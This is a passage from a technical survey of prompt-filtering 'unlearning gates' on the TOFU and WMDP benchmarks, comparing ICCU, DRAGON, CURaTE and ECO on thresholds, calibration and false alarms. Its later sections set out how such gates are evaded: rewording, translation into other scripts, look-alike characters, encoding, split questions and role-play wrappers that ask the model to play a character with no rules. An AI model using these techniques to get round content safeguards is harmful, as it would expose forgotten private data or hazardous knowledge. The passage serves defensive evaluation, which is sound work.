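A language model can also decide whether a text falls under a request, without training for the task. On TOFU, Thaker and colleagues asked GPT-4 and LLaMA-2-7b whether a text contained "information about any of these people", followed by the list of forgotten authors, and told the model to answer yes or no. The text was the system's answer, as in their keyword test. They also added an output layer to LLaMA-2-7b and trained only that layer.

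In the table, "withheld" is the forget accuracy and "kept" is the retain accuracy, measured as in the keyword test.

| Authors on the list | GPT-4 withheld | GPT-4 kept | LLaMA-2-7b withheld | LLaMA-2-7b kept | Trained layer withheld | Trained layer kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95.0% | 99.8% | 82.5% | 75.3% | 97% | 99% |
| 10 | 97.5% | 99.6% | 99.5% | 9.9% | 99% | 99% |
| 20 | 92.2% | 99.5% | 92.5% | 21.2% | 97% | 93% |

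With ten names on the list, LLaMA-2-7b answered yes to nearly every prompt, so its 99.5% in the "withheld" column doesn't show that it could tell which prompts to withhold. The length of the list can't be the whole explanation, because the model did slightly better with 20 names than with 10. Thaker and colleagues suggest that the particular names may matter. The trained layer fixed most of the problem but needed labelled examples and a separate training run for each forget set. Its advantage is that it runs on the operator's own machines, which would suit a hospital, for example, that might not be allowed to send patient information to GPT-4.

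The DRAGON comparison's figures for GPT-4o are identical to GPT-4's "withheld" figures, so they probably came from this test, in which the filter checked answers and not prompts.

Pan and Wang (2026), in *ICCU*, asked the same kind of question about the user's prompt, with all 20 names on the list. Llama-3-8B-Instruct caught 51% of the questions about the 20 authors and wrongly flagged 15% of the others. Llama-2-7B-chat caught only 18% and wrongly flagged 2%. A Llama 2 model answered yes far too often in one test and far too rarely in the other, which suggests that small models of that generation were very sensitive to the set-up. Current models would probably handle 20 names easily, but they would still have to read the full list for every prompt, and each request to forget something makes the list longer.

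Thaker and colleagues could no longer check answers when they turned to WMDP, because its questions are multiple choice and an answer of "B" doesn't reveal the topic of the question. They checked the prompt instead. They first used LLaMA-2-7b to classify whether the prompt touched on topics such as biology or computer science at all. If it did, they used the same model to classify whether the prompt would suit a college exam, the same test that the GPT-4o filter used in the DRAGON comparison. Without the first step, the filter would have flagged unrelated prompts, such as a request for a pancake recipe, because they wouldn't suit a biology exam.

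This filter lowered accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 63.7% to 47.5%, which is still well above chance, and lowered accuracy on MMLU from 58.1% to 56.6%. Pan and Wang measured the filter's decisions directly, using newer models. With Qwen3-14B, it flagged 47% of the biology questions, 60% of the cybersecurity questions and 76% of the chemistry questions, but also 28% of MMLU. The filter's test, whether a request is suitable for a college exam, is a rough substitute for a description of what the request covers.

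### ICCU, step by step

Pan and Wang's own system, ICCU, gives the language model such descriptions, but only a few at a time. It prepares them when a request arrives.

1. An embedding model turns every example in the forget set into a vector. A standard algorithm, k-means, sorts the vectors into clusters and computes the centre of each cluster, which is the average of its vectors.
2. A language model reads a sample of examples from one cluster and writes a rule in plain English for recognising similar requests. One rule from the biology questions covers "detailed instructions for synthesizing hazardous chemical or biological agents". The model repeats this for every cluster.
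3. ICCU saves each rule with its cluster centre and deletes the examples. To cancel a request later, the operator deletes its rules and centres.

When a user sends a prompt, ICCU checks it in two stages.

4. It embeds the prompt and measures the average distance to the k nearest centres, where each distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity. If the average is above the threshold, the prompt goes straight to the main model. This is the reverse of a similarity score, since a low distance means a close match.
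5. If the prompt is close enough, a language model reads it together with the rules for the three nearest centres and decides whether it matches any of them. ICCU refuses the prompt if the model outputs "yes". Anything else, including an unreadable output, lets the prompt through.

The main tests used k = 1, so the average was the distance to the nearest centre. Raising k to 5 lowered recall on biology from 96.8% to 93.3% and raised wrong refusals on MMLU from 3.1% to 3.8%.

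The readable rules let an operator see what the gate blocks and correct any that are too broad. Pan and Wang also say that nobody can recover the original examples from the rules and centres, which seems too confident. A rule about Hsiao Yun-Hwa would probably have to name her to be useful. If a cluster contains only one question, its centre is that question's embedding, which an attacker may be able to turn back into text. In one series of tests, Pan and Wang used up to 40 clusters for a request with 40 questions.

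### What each check contributes

Pan and Wang ran each of the two checks alone and then both together, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct reading the rules. The first three columns show recall and the fourth shows false alarms.

| Checks used | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | WMDP chemistry | Wrong refusals, MMLU | Time per MMLU question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance only | 98.8% | 98.3% | 99.3% | 5.0% | 41 ms |
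| Rules only | 97.8% | 98.6% | 93.9% | 27.4% | 139 ms |
| Both | 96.8% | 97.1% | 93.4% | 3.1% | 45 ms |

ICCU built its clusters and rules from the same WMDP questions it was tested on, so the recall figures don't show how well it would catch new hazardous questions. The MMLU figures are more informative about the rules, which by themselves led the language model to refuse more than a quarter of ordinary exam questions. The distance check kept most of those questions from reaching the model.

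The distance check and the language model tend to raise false alarms on the same questions. On MMLU, the distance check wrongly flagged 5.0% of questions and the language model 27.4%. If these errors were independent, both checks would wrongly flag only about 1.4% of questions, but they flagged 3.1%. An exam question close to a cluster centre is also more likely to look like a match for the rules. The language model cleared only about four in ten of the questions that the distance check wrongly flagged.

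The distance check and the rules miss mostly different questions, so their misses add up when the two are combined. In chemistry, the distance check missed 0.7%, the rules missed 6.1%, and the combined gate missed 6.6%. Across all three subjects, adding the rules to the distance check let through about 74 more of the 3,668 WMDP questions and avoided flagging roughly 270 of MMLU's 14,000. That could be a good trade for a service where almost all prompts are harmless, but it looks worse if a single missed question could help someone make a weapon.

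On TOFU, the rules were a poor tradeoff. For the 20-author request, they reduced wrong refusals from 0.9% to 0.6%, or by about 11 of 3,600 questions. They also reduced recall from 97.3% to 92.5%, which let through about 19 more of the 400 forget questions. Pan and Wang mention the extra time as the drawback of the rules, but the lost recall seems more serious.

The quality of the rules also varied between runs. With cybersecurity as the only request, the rules alone refused about 4% of MMLU in one run and 56% in another, depending on the embedding model and the number of clusters. In the second run, the distance check reduced the combined gate's refusals to 4.6%.

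False alarms can still increase as requests accumulate. When Pan and Wang processed 20 requests covering five authors each, the refusal rate for each earlier request changed by at most two percentage points. Wrong refusals about 100 other authors rose from 2% after the first request to 5% after the last, when the store held 400 rules.

### Time per query

The combined gate took 116 to 204 milliseconds for a WMDP question but 45 for an MMLU question, because most MMLU questions never reached the language model. The same happened on TOFU. With the 20-author request in force, the gate took 84 milliseconds for a question about a forgotten author and 2 for a question about anyone else. A user could in principle tell from this difference which names are on the list, although the time the main model needs to write an answer may hide it.

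When the rules clear a prompt, ICCU calls the main model again to write the answer. Pan and Wang also tried a version in which the model writes a verdict and an answer in one call, and ICCU replaces the answer with a refusal if the verdict is yes. With Qwen3-14B, the single call lowered recall from 96.0% to 91.1% on biology and from 94.3% to 88.8% on cybersecurity, but raised it slightly on chemistry. Wrong refusals on MMLU fell from 3.3% to 2.8%.

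### Moving the distance threshold

Pan and Wang varied the distance threshold from 0.20 to 0.45, where a higher value counts more prompts as close. As the threshold increased, wrong refusals on MMLU rose sharply with the distance check alone but stayed fairly flat when a language model also checked the prompts, because it cleared many of the additional ones. The second check therefore reduces the harm from a badly chosen threshold.

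The 5.0% false alarm rate for the distance check may result from how the threshold was set. Pan and Wang say that they set it from the forget examples alone, at the distance that includes 95% of them. With such a threshold, the false alarm rate on MMLU should vary with the embedding model, but it was exactly 5.0% in most of the WMDP runs. In the runs where it was higher, the distance check caught exactly 95.0% of the biology or cybersecurity questions. This suggests that the threshold was also loosened, where necessary, until 5% of MMLU questions counted as close to the forget examples. An operator would need a collection of out-of-scope prompts to do the same.

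The language model can only overturn a refusal. If the question about Jane Austen's father is close to a cluster of questions about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's family, the model can use a rule that names Hsiao Yun-Hwa to let the question through. But better rules cannot help with a question that mentions only *The Immutable Laws of Engineering Leadership* if it is too far from every cluster centre, because the language model never receives it.

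Raising the distance threshold would send more of these questions to the language model, along with more harmless ones. If the threshold were so high that every prompt counted as close, the gate would be as slow and as prone to false alarms as the rules alone.

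## Choosing the threshold

A lower threshold catches more in-scope prompts but also refuses more harmless ones, so the right setting depends on what each mistake costs. Let q be the probability that a prompt is in scope. Letting it through has an expected cost of q × C_leak, and refusing it has an expected cost of (1 − q) × C_refusal. Refusing is cheaper when

q > C_refusal ÷ (C_refusal + C_leak)

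If one leak is as bad as 99 wrong refusals, the gate should refuse any prompt with more than a 1% chance of being in scope. An operator might decide that leaking a birthday already printed in newspapers is no worse than two or three wrong refusals, but 99 is probably far too low for instructions that could help someone make a weapon.

The operator has to estimate q from labelled prompts, because a cosine similarity of 0.8 doesn't mean an 80% chance that a prompt is in scope. The estimate depends on what share of those prompts is in scope. Suppose half of a test set is in scope, and so are nine in ten of the prompts that score around 0.85. If only 1 in 1,000 live prompts is in scope, the odds at that score fall from 9:1 to 9:999, which makes q about 0.9%. If a leak is 99 times as bad as a wrong refusal, the gate should refuse when q is above 1%, so it should refuse these prompts on the test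 set and answer them in live use.

### One threshold for every dataset

The threshold is the only setting an operator has to tune in CURaTE. Bae and colleagues tried every value from 0.01 to 0.99 on four datasets and computed F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR ÷ (P + R). F1 was fairly stable for thresholds between 0.7 and 0.9.

| Dataset | F1 at a threshold of 0.8 | Threshold in the main tests |
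|---|---|---|
| TOFU | 0.96 | 0.8 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.90 | 0.8 |
| RETURN | 0.84 | 0.9 |
| ScienceQA | 0.80 | 0.9 |

Bae and colleagues suggest 0.8 as a default for operators who have no labelled prompts. This default did worst on the two datasets for which they chose 0.9. On RETURN, a threshold of 0.8 probably causes wrong refusals, because half the questions about each target are harmless.

F1 can stay the same while the two error rates change a lot, because a gain in precision can cancel a loss in recall. An F1 of 0.84 could mean 75% precision and 95% recall, or the reverse. F1 also gives precision and recall equal weight, but an operator would rarely consider a leak and a wrong refusal equally bad.

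### Calibration on held-out prompts

An operator with labelled prompts can set some aside, try different thresholds on them and keep the one with the best balance of errors. Liu and colleagues did this for ECO. They also tried split conformal prediction, in which the operator chooses an error rate, α, and uses the prompts set aside (the calibration set) to calculate the threshold.

1. For each calibration prompt, compute a *nonconformity score*: 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. A high score means that the classifier was badly wrong.
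2. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This quantile is the cut-off.
3. For a new prompt, compute the score that each label would get if it were correct. The *prediction set* contains every label whose score is no higher than the cut-off.
4. If the set contains "in scope", treat the prompt as in scope, even if the set contains "out of scope" as well.

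In an invented example with ten calibration prompts, the classifier gives the five in-scope prompts probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.35 of being in scope, so their scores are 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.65. It gives the five out-of-scope prompts probabilities of 0.01, 0.03, 0.08, 0.20 and 0.75 of being in scope, which are also their scores because their correct label is "out of scope".

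From lowest to highest, the scores are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.65 and 0.75. With α = 0.2, the position is 11 × 0.8 = 8.8, which rounds up to 9, so the cut-off is the ninth score, 0.65.

| Probability of being in scope | Score for "in scope" | Score for "out of scope" | Prediction set | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | In scope | Stop |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 | Both | Stop |
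| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 | Out of scope | Let through |

With only two labels, the procedure is equivalent to an ordinary threshold on the probability that a prompt is in scope, set at 1 minus the cut-off, here 0.35. In Liu and colleagues' own toy example, α is 0.05 and the cut-off is 0.93, so the gate stops any prompt with a probability of at least 7%.

The rule can be less cautious if the classifier does well on the calibration set, because the cut-off can then drop below 0.5, which pushes the threshold above 0.5. With a cut-off of 0.3, a prompt with a probability of 0.6 gets scores of 0.4 and 0.6 for the two labels. Both scores are above the cut-off, so the prediction set is empty and the gate lets the prompt through.

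### What the guarantee covers

Split conformal prediction guarantees that the prediction set contains the correct label with a probability of at least 1 − α, provided the new prompt comes from the same source as the calibration prompts. In that case, the new prompt's score is equally likely to take any of the 11 places in the combined order, so it has a 9 in 11 (82%) chance of being among the first nine.

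The guarantee is an average over all prompts. If 1 prompt in 1,000 is in scope, a gate can miss every one of them and still be right 99.9% of the time. An operator can avoid this by setting the cut-off from in-scope calibration prompts alone, which keeps the expected share of missed in-scope prompts at or below α. For α = 1%, this requires at least 99 such prompts. This method does not limit false alarms.

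The guarantee no longer holds when users word their questions differently from the calibration prompts. Suppose every in-scope calibration prompt names Hsiao Yun-Hwa, but some users ask about "the author of *The Immutable Laws of Engineering Leadership*". The classifier may be much less confident about their prompts, and the gate could miss all of them. The calibration scores don't show how large the drop in confidence is.

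Liu and colleagues' results for the WMDP classifier that had seen only two chemistry questions show the effect of such a mismatch.

| How they set the threshold | WMDP questions missed | Retain questions flagged | General benchmark questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.5 | 26.8% | 8.4% | 18.5% |
| Tuned on held-out prompts | 27.2% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| Conformal prediction | 12.5% | 10.2% | 8.4% |

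Conformal prediction halved the number of missed hazardous questions but still missed one in eight. It also flagged six times as many retain questions as the tuned threshold did.

Conformal prediction missed fewer questions than the fixed threshold, so its threshold must have been below 0.5. With the same classifier, a lower threshold can't reduce false alarms on general questions, yet in the last column they fall from 18.5% to 8.4%. Either the rows come from different classifiers or one of the figures is wrong.

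Liu and colleagues advise choosing between these methods by testing them on a relatively large held-out set. They suggest conformal prediction for high-risk content, to reduce false positives. In this test, however, it produced more false positives than the tuned threshold and fewer misses. The reduction in misses is a better reason to use it for such content.

### False alarms on ordinary prompts

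Wang and colleagues tested DRAGON on 400 prompts from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and 400 from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions. None of these prompts was related to the forget sets. The table shows the share that each gate wrongly flagged.

| Gate | SimpleQA | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
| TOFU, 20 authors | 1% | 1% |
| WMDP | 11% | 5% |

Wang and colleagues describe these rates as low, but that seems generous for the WMDP gate, which would refuse one factual question in nine. The same gate flagged fewer than 1% of MMLU questions, but its classifier had been trained on questions of that kind. The false alarm rate on one kind of harmless prompt can therefore be a poor estimate of the rate on another.

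To see what these rates would mean in live use, assume that 1 prompt in 1,000 is in scope, though the real share would probably be far lower for a request about one private person. Out of a million prompts, 1,000 are then in scope, and a gate with perfect recall catches them all.

| False alarm rate | Harmless prompts refused | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 109,890 | 0.9% |
| 5% | 49,950 | 2.0% |
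| 1% | 9,990 | 9.1% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 50.0% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 90.9% |

If 1 in 1,000 prompts is in scope and a gate has 95% recall and a 1% false alarm rate, about ten of every eleven refusals are mistakes. F1 also depends heavily on the mix of prompts. The same gate has an F1 of 0.16 with that mix, but 0.96 if a quarter of the prompts are in scope.

Low precision may still be acceptable, because the gate with 9.1% precision refuses only about 1 harmless prompt in 100. Suppose a lower threshold raises recall from 95% to 99% and the false alarm rate from 0.5% to 1%. Per million prompts, the lower threshold prevents 40 more leaks and causes 4,995 more wrong refusals. The change is worthwhile only if a leak is at least 125 times as bad as a wrong refusal.

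Confirming a very low false alarm rate takes a large test. If a gate flags none of n harmless prompts, the operator can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 ÷ n. With 400 prompts, that limit is 0.75%, and precision could still be as low as 12%. ECO's TOFU classifier flagged none of 41,297 benchmark questions, which puts the rate below 0.01% for prompts of that kind. But chatbot users also ask about authors' parents, and general benchmarks contain few such questions.

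Misses are even harder to measure after launch. An operator can review a sample of refusals to estimate precision, but the logs don't show which of the prompts that the gate let through were in scope. *Closing the Operational Gap in Semantic Caching* (2026) makes the same point about caches, which also have to find a match among stored prompts. If 1 prompt in 1,000 is in scope and recall is 95%, reviewers would have to read about 20,000 prompts that the gate let through to find one miss. They could start with prompts just below the threshold, but would then overlook indirect questions with low scores. A better check is to send the gate new in-scope questions written for the purpose.

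Bae and colleagues propose adjusting the threshold by watching whether the refusal rate stays stable. A sudden jump could come from more false alarms or from a news story that led more people to ask about someone on the list.

### How false alarms grow with the store

If each of M stored entries wrongly matches a given harmless prompt with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is

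1 − (1 − p)^M

If p is 1 in 100,000, the gate refuses about 10% of harmless prompts when the store has 10,000 entries and about 63% when it has 100,000.

This value of p is realistic for some prompts. With about 400 questions in its store and a threshold of 0.8, DRAGON wrongly flagged 0.53% of questions about other TOFU authors, which implies a p of 0.000013. With 10,000 similar entries, the gate would flag 12% of such questions. Most live prompts look much less like the stored ones, so their p should be lower.

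The independence assumption ignores how unevenly false alarms are spread across prompts. Suppose p is 0.0001 for a tenth of harmless prompts, such as questions about where somebody was born, and zero for the rest, such as recipes. The average is still 0.00001. With 100,000 entries, the gate refuses 10% of harmless prompts instead of 63%, but that 10% includes practically every question about where somebody was born.

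Overlap between stored questions also lowers the total. But the rate can be higher than the formula gives. If no two entries ever matched the same prompt, the rate would be M × p, which reaches 100% at 100,000 entries.

Published tests of unlearning gates use much smaller stores. The clearest evidence that wrong refusals increase with store size comes from ICCU, where they rose from 2% to 5% as the store reached 400 rules. Wang and colleagues call scaling to millions of rules an open challenge.

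Evidence from larger stores comes from semantic caches, which save money by reusing a language model's old answer when a new prompt is similar enough to an earlier one. *When Classic Cache Policies Fail* (2026) reports that retrieval gets worse as a cache grows, even with unlimited storage, because similar entries on different topics crowd the embedding space. The share of prompts the cache could serve peaked at a certain size and then declined.

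In *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching*, Xin and Abouelseoud (2026) replayed 60,000 chatbot prompts and 150,000 search queries, adding each one to the cache as it arrived. With a loose threshold, the cache served wrong answers to 11% to 34% of requests. The true rates are probably lower, because a blinded human check found that the datasets' labels were unreliable for very similar prompts.

Raising the threshold as the store grows would limit false alarms. To keep them at 1% with 100,000 entries, p would have to be about 1 in 10 million. But if all entries share one threshold, raising it with each new request makes the gate slightly more likely to miss questions about people who filed earlier requests.

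### A threshold for each entry

Many ordinary prompts resemble a question such as "Where was Hsiao Yun-Hwa born?", but few resemble a question about an unusual event in her life, so the first question needs a stricter threshold. In *vCache*, Schroeder, Desai and colleagues (2025) examined 45,000 samples from a semantic cache and found that the best threshold differed substantially from one stored prompt to another. They also found that the similarity scores of right and wrong matches overlapped heavily.

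vCache therefore learns a threshold for each entry as prompts arrive. When an entry is the nearest neighbour of a new prompt but vCache still sends the prompt to the model, it records the similarity and whether the stored answer would have been right. It fits an S-shaped curve to these records to estimate the chance that a match at a given similarity is correct.

The user sets a maximum error rate, and vCache meets it by sometimes calling the model even when a match looks good. If the limit is 1% and a match has a 95% chance of being correct, vCache calls the model 80% of the time. The probability of a correct answer is then 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.99. Because it may have few records, vCache uses a cautious estimate of the chance that a match is correct. Schroeder and colleagues report that vCache reused up to 12.5 times as many answers as the methods they compared it to and made up to 26 times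 fewer errors.

vCache's approach doesn't transfer easily to an unlearning gate, because missing a match has different consequences. A cache that misses a match only has to generate another answer, so a cache that never reused anything would satisfy vCache's guarantee. A gate that never fired would be useless, because it would let through every prompt that asks for forgotten content.

Labels are also harder to get for a gate than for a cache. A cache can compare the stored answer with a new one, but a gate like CURaTE stores no answers. In Xin and Abouelseoud's copy of vCache, an entry couldn't fire until it had six records, two of them artificial. If 1,000 in-scope prompts a year were spread over 10,000 stored questions, most questions would receive none. A person who asks to be forgotten also expects protection from the first day.

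An operator could instead set each threshold from harmless prompts, which are plentiful. When a request arrives, the gate would compare it with a sample of a million ordinary prompts and choose the lowest threshold that at most one of them exceeds. This would hold p to about 1 in a million for each entry, or roughly 1% in total for a store of 10,000. Someone would have to check the closest matches, since a few might be in scope. The method controls only false alarms, so a common type of question could get a threshold so high that most rewordings get past it.

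Another option is to set two thresholds and have a second model judge the cases in between, much as ICCU has a language model read the prompts that pass its distance check. Xin and Abouelseoud accepted every match with a similarity of at least 0.97, rejected those below a lower threshold and had a small model check the rest. With a perfect checker, the cache could reuse answers for an extra 20 to 28 requests in every 100 at the same error rate. With an off-the-shelf model, the gain was at most 3.1 requests in every 100 on the chatbot prompts, and results on the search queries got worse. After they trained the model on labelled borderline cases from each dataset, it beat a single threshold in all 18 settings they compared.

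That training became harmful on customer-support messages spanning several years, because the share of correct matches drifted. A gate's traffic could shift in the same way, for example when a forgotten person is suddenly in the news, so the operator would have to keep collecting labels and rechecking the thresholds.

### Merging entries

Merging similar entries made detection less accurate in one test, even though false alarms grow with the number of entries. Bae and colleagues merged entries using k-means, the clustering algorithm that ICCU also uses, in a store whose vectors they had already compressed. Precision fell from 0.880 to 0.868 and recall from 0.923 to 0.899.

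Merging reportedly removed 90% of the entries, but the storage figures suggest 10%. The four benchmarks have about 3,900 stored questions, which take up 0.12 MB at 32 bytes each. Removing 90% of them should have saved about 0.11 MB, but the store shrank by only 0.012 MB. If merging 10% of the entries did this much damage, merging most of them could do far more.

The toy vectors from earlier suggest one reason. Suppose Hsiao Yun-Hwa and another author have asked to be forgotten, and the store holds a question about each author's parents, with the vectors (4, 0, 1) and (4, 0, −1). An algorithm that groups similar vectors could replace them with their average, (4, 0, 0). The questions about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father and Jane Austen's father then both score 0.94, because averaging has removed the entry for the person and left only the template.

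Merging the stored questions about each person works better in this example. The average of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's two stored questions, (4, 0, 1) and (0, 4, 1), is (2, 2, 1). The question about her father scores 0.86 against this average and the question about Austen's father scores 0.71, so a threshold of 0.80 separates them. Merging would suit a request to forget everything about a person, but if the request covers only selected facts, the merged entry could also match questions about other facts.

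An operator can also reduce the number of comparisons by having the gate check a prompt that contains a listed name only against that person's entries, so other people's entries don't add false alarms. Prompts without a listed name would still need a search of the whole store, preferably with a stricter threshold. Bae and colleagues suggest handling very large numbers of requests by periodically retraining the language model without the forgotten content, after which the operator could delete those entries.

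## Reworded, misspelt, translated and encoded prompts

A user can ask about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father in Portuguese, with her name misspelt, or as a line in a role-play. The correct answer is still "a civil engineer", so the prompt is still in scope. But a gate detects the question by the name, the words it shares with a stored question, or the vector that an embedding model or classifier computes from it. Each change removes some of this evidence.

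| Change to the prompt | Name | Shared words | Meaning vector | Checks likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording that keeps the name | Kept | About half lost | Mostly kept | Word overlap |
| Typos and look-alike characters | Lost if they fall in the name | Partly lost | Weakened | Exact name match |
| Translation, same alphabet | Usually kept | Mostly lost | Kept if the model is multilingual | Word overlap, English-only embeddings and classifiers |
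| Translation, different script | Lost | Lost | Kept if the model is multilingual | Name match, word overlap, English-only embeddings and classifiers |
| Role-play or other added text | Kept | Kept but diluted | Weakened | Embeddings with a strict threshold, ROUGE-L |
| Question split into pieces | Lost if the split falls in the name | Partly kept | Weakened | Embeddings, sometimes name match |
| Encoding | Lost | Lost | Mostly lost | All of them |

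Most of the measurements below come from the people who built the gates. They tested fixed changes to benchmark questions, which are easier for a gate to detect than prompts from a user who adjusts them after every refusal.

### Rewording

In *SAUL*, a paper about editing model weights, Choi, Yang and Park (2026) measured how much of a question remains after a language model rewords it. They told the model to keep the exact meaning, change the sentence structure and avoid copying more than three words in a row. It turned "What does Hsiao Yun-Hwa identify as in terms of gender?" into "How does Hsiao Yun-Hwa classify herself regarding gender?"

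Across 400 TOFU forget questions, the average ROUGE-L score between a question and its rewording was 0.52. The question about Matej Kovařík's father scored 0.75 against the one about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father, so a typical rewording shares less wording with the original than the same question about someone else does.

The average cosine similarity was 0.929, with a standard deviation of 0.04. If the values follow a bell curve, nearly all the rewordings would score above 0.8, but about 23% would fall below 0.9, the threshold that Bae and colleagues used for RETURN. CURaTE uses a different embedding model, so its figure could be higher or lower.

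Pan and Wang tested ICCU and a linear classifier on the rewordings that come with TOFU. The classifier had caught every forget question in the original wording, which it had trained on. On the rewordings it caught 95% for the 2-author request, 94% for 10 authors and 92% for 20. ICCU caught 95%, 94% and 94%, about the same as with the original wording, but its false alarm rate for the 20-author request rose from 0.6% to 1.4%. Neither gate has much trouble with rewording, and the classifier's perfect score on the original questions came mostly from memorisation.

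Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rephrase forget questions to confuse DRAGON's detector, and also cut them down to a few key terms.

| Prompts | TOFU, 20 authors | WMDP |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 98% |
| Rephrased | 100% | 96% |
| Keywords and short phrases | 100% | 97% |
| Misspelt, look-alike characters or odd spacing | 99% | 95% |

The TOFU column may be weak evidence of how well DRAGON's gate handles rewording. A forgotten author's name is enough to trigger the gate on TOFU, and a faithful rewording of a question about Hsiao Yun-Hwa has to keep her name to make clear whom it is about. A plain name search would probably have scored nearly as well. Wang and colleagues would have had to run the test without the name match to measure what the stored paraphrases contribute.

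The WMDP column is better evidence because recall fell by only one to three points even though there is no name to match. But this gate also wrongly flagged many SimpleQA and Alpaca prompts, and a gate that flags so many prompts will catch many reworded ones too.

### O3's failure on reworded questions

Some methods that edit weights also depend on recognising the prompt. O3 trains a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, to suppress the forgotten content. It also trains a detector that measures how close each prompt is to the forget set, and it applies the adapter more strongly to closer prompts.

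Bae and colleagues used O3 to unlearn four school subjects from ScienceQA, one after another. The model's accuracy on the forgotten subjects after the four rounds was 20.7%, 4.6%, 10.1% and 11.8% on the original questions. It was much higher on reworded questions, and they call O3 "surprisingly brittle" to slight changes in wording.

It is unclear which part failed. The detector may have judged the reworded questions too far from the forget set, or the adapter may have learned to suppress answers only to the original wording. O3 did score low on reworded questions about forgotten TOFU authors, with an overlap of 0.083 in the last stage. But it scored only 0.093 on questions about the authors it was supposed to remember, so by then it was suppressing almost everything.

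Tests that score the model's answers can also make a gate look better at catching rewordings than it is. Choi and colleagues found that a small model with no unlearning correctly answered 86% of questions about ten TOFU authors in the original wording, but only 61.5% of the rewordings. The model had learned the answers from the original questions and produced them less reliably when the wording changed. If a gate misses a reworded question and the model then answers it wrongly, the result looks the same as successful forgetting. Measuring recall on the gate's own decisions avoids this problem.

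### Translation

Pan and Wang translated the TOFU questions into six languages using NLLB-200, a machine translation model. The table shows the results for the 20-author request.

| Language | Classifier, recall | ICCU, recall | Classifier, false alarms | ICCU, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 100.0% | 92.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Spanish | 71.7% | 94.0% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| French | 49.2% | 93.8% | 0.1% | 1.8% |
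| Italian | 17.0% | 93.7% | 0.0% | 1.4% |
| Portuguese | 11.5% | 92.5% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Russian | 11.3% | 94.5% | 0.2% | 4.9% |
| Chinese | 6.7% | 90.7% | 0.6% | 27.7% |

The classifier was trained only on English questions, and it missed almost nine in ten of the Portuguese questions it should have caught. An operator who tested it only in English would not have found this problem.

Results in one language don't predict results in a similar one either. Spanish and Portuguese are closely related, but the classifier caught six times as many questions in Spanish as in Portuguese. A classifier therefore needs to be tested separately in every language that users can write in.

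Pan and Wang attribute ICCU's steady recall to its multilingual embedding model, which they say makes up for the language model's weaker command of other languages. This can only be part of the explanation, because the language model has to confirm every refusal and so must have classified at least 92.5% of the Portuguese questions correctly.

ICCU had high recall in Chinese, but it also refused more than a quarter of the questions about other authors. Pan and Wang attribute this to the embedding model placing forget and retain questions too close together, but the language model should still have let those questions through. One possible but untested reason it didn't is that the translations wrote the authors' names in Chinese characters, while the rules, which a language model wrote from English questions, presumably had them in Latin letters. The language model would then have had more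 difficulty distinguishing the authors and would have relied mainly on the topic.

A name search would probably still work on most of the Spanish, French, Italian and Portuguese questions, since those languages usually leave foreign names unchanged. It would fail on the Russian and Chinese ones unless the operator had listed the name in those scripts.

DRAGON's results fit this. Wang and colleagues translated only the author's name in each question. The detector caught every question when they used French, but "Hsiao Yun-Hwa" is spelled the same in French, so this was hardly a test. With a mix of four languages, recall fell to 97% for the two smaller requests and 88% for the 20-author request, which means it missed about 48 of 400 questions. If some of the four languages use another script, the exact name match would fail in those languages and only cosine similarity could catch the question.

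Editing the model's weights doesn't avoid the language problem. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2026) extended TOFU to five languages and found that a model made to forget facts in one language often still gave them in another. Forgetting carried over best between languages of the same family that share a script. The researchers also recovered 50% of the unlearned knowledge in one model and 90% in another by pushing the model's internal activity in a single direction, which suggests the editing hid the facts without erasing them.

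For *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) built a much larger benchmark, with 174 combinations of language and script and 25 types of paraphrase. In their tests of edited models, asking for the answer in a different language sometimes recovered a forgotten fact. An input gate should handle that case better than an edited model, because the question is still in English and contains the name. A filter that searches the output for "civil engineer" would miss an answer in another language.

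Skow and colleagues consider unlearning in every language impractical because each additional language further damages unrelated abilities. Instead, they choose a few languages from which forgetting is likely to spread to the rest. Adding a language to a gate doesn't harm the model, but it can cause more false alarms, as happened with ICCU in Chinese.

### Typos and look-alike characters

A single wrong letter makes an exact name search miss the name. It affects an embedding less, because the other words still indicate the topic. But the tokenizer often splits a misspelt word into fragments that rarely appeared together in the model's training data, so a prompt with many errors gets a less reliable embedding.

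Look-alike characters have the same effect without looking like mistakes. The Latin "o" and the Cyrillic "о" look the same on most screens, but a computer stores them as different characters, so a string search for one doesn't match the other.

DRAGON's typo test gave each prompt one random kind of error: a keyboard slip, a common misspelling, shuffled letters within a word, or a cut-off. The detector caught 97% of the prompts when the request was to forget 2 authors, 98% for 10 authors and 97% for 20. On a separate set with misspellings, look-alike characters and odd spacing, it caught 99% of the TOFU prompts.

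These rates are high, but Wang and colleagues don't report how often the errors fell in the author's name. In "What is the profession of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father?" the name is two words out of eight, so a random error usually leaves it intact and the name match still works. Honest users probably make more errors in an unfamiliar name than in "profession" or "father". A harder test would put every error in the name and show whether the cosine similarity can make up for the lost match.

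### Role-play and split questions

A user can also surround the question with other text, such as an instruction to play a character who has no rules. This is meant to stop the main model from refusing, but it can also defeat embedding-based detection, because the vector then represents the character and the instructions as well as the question.

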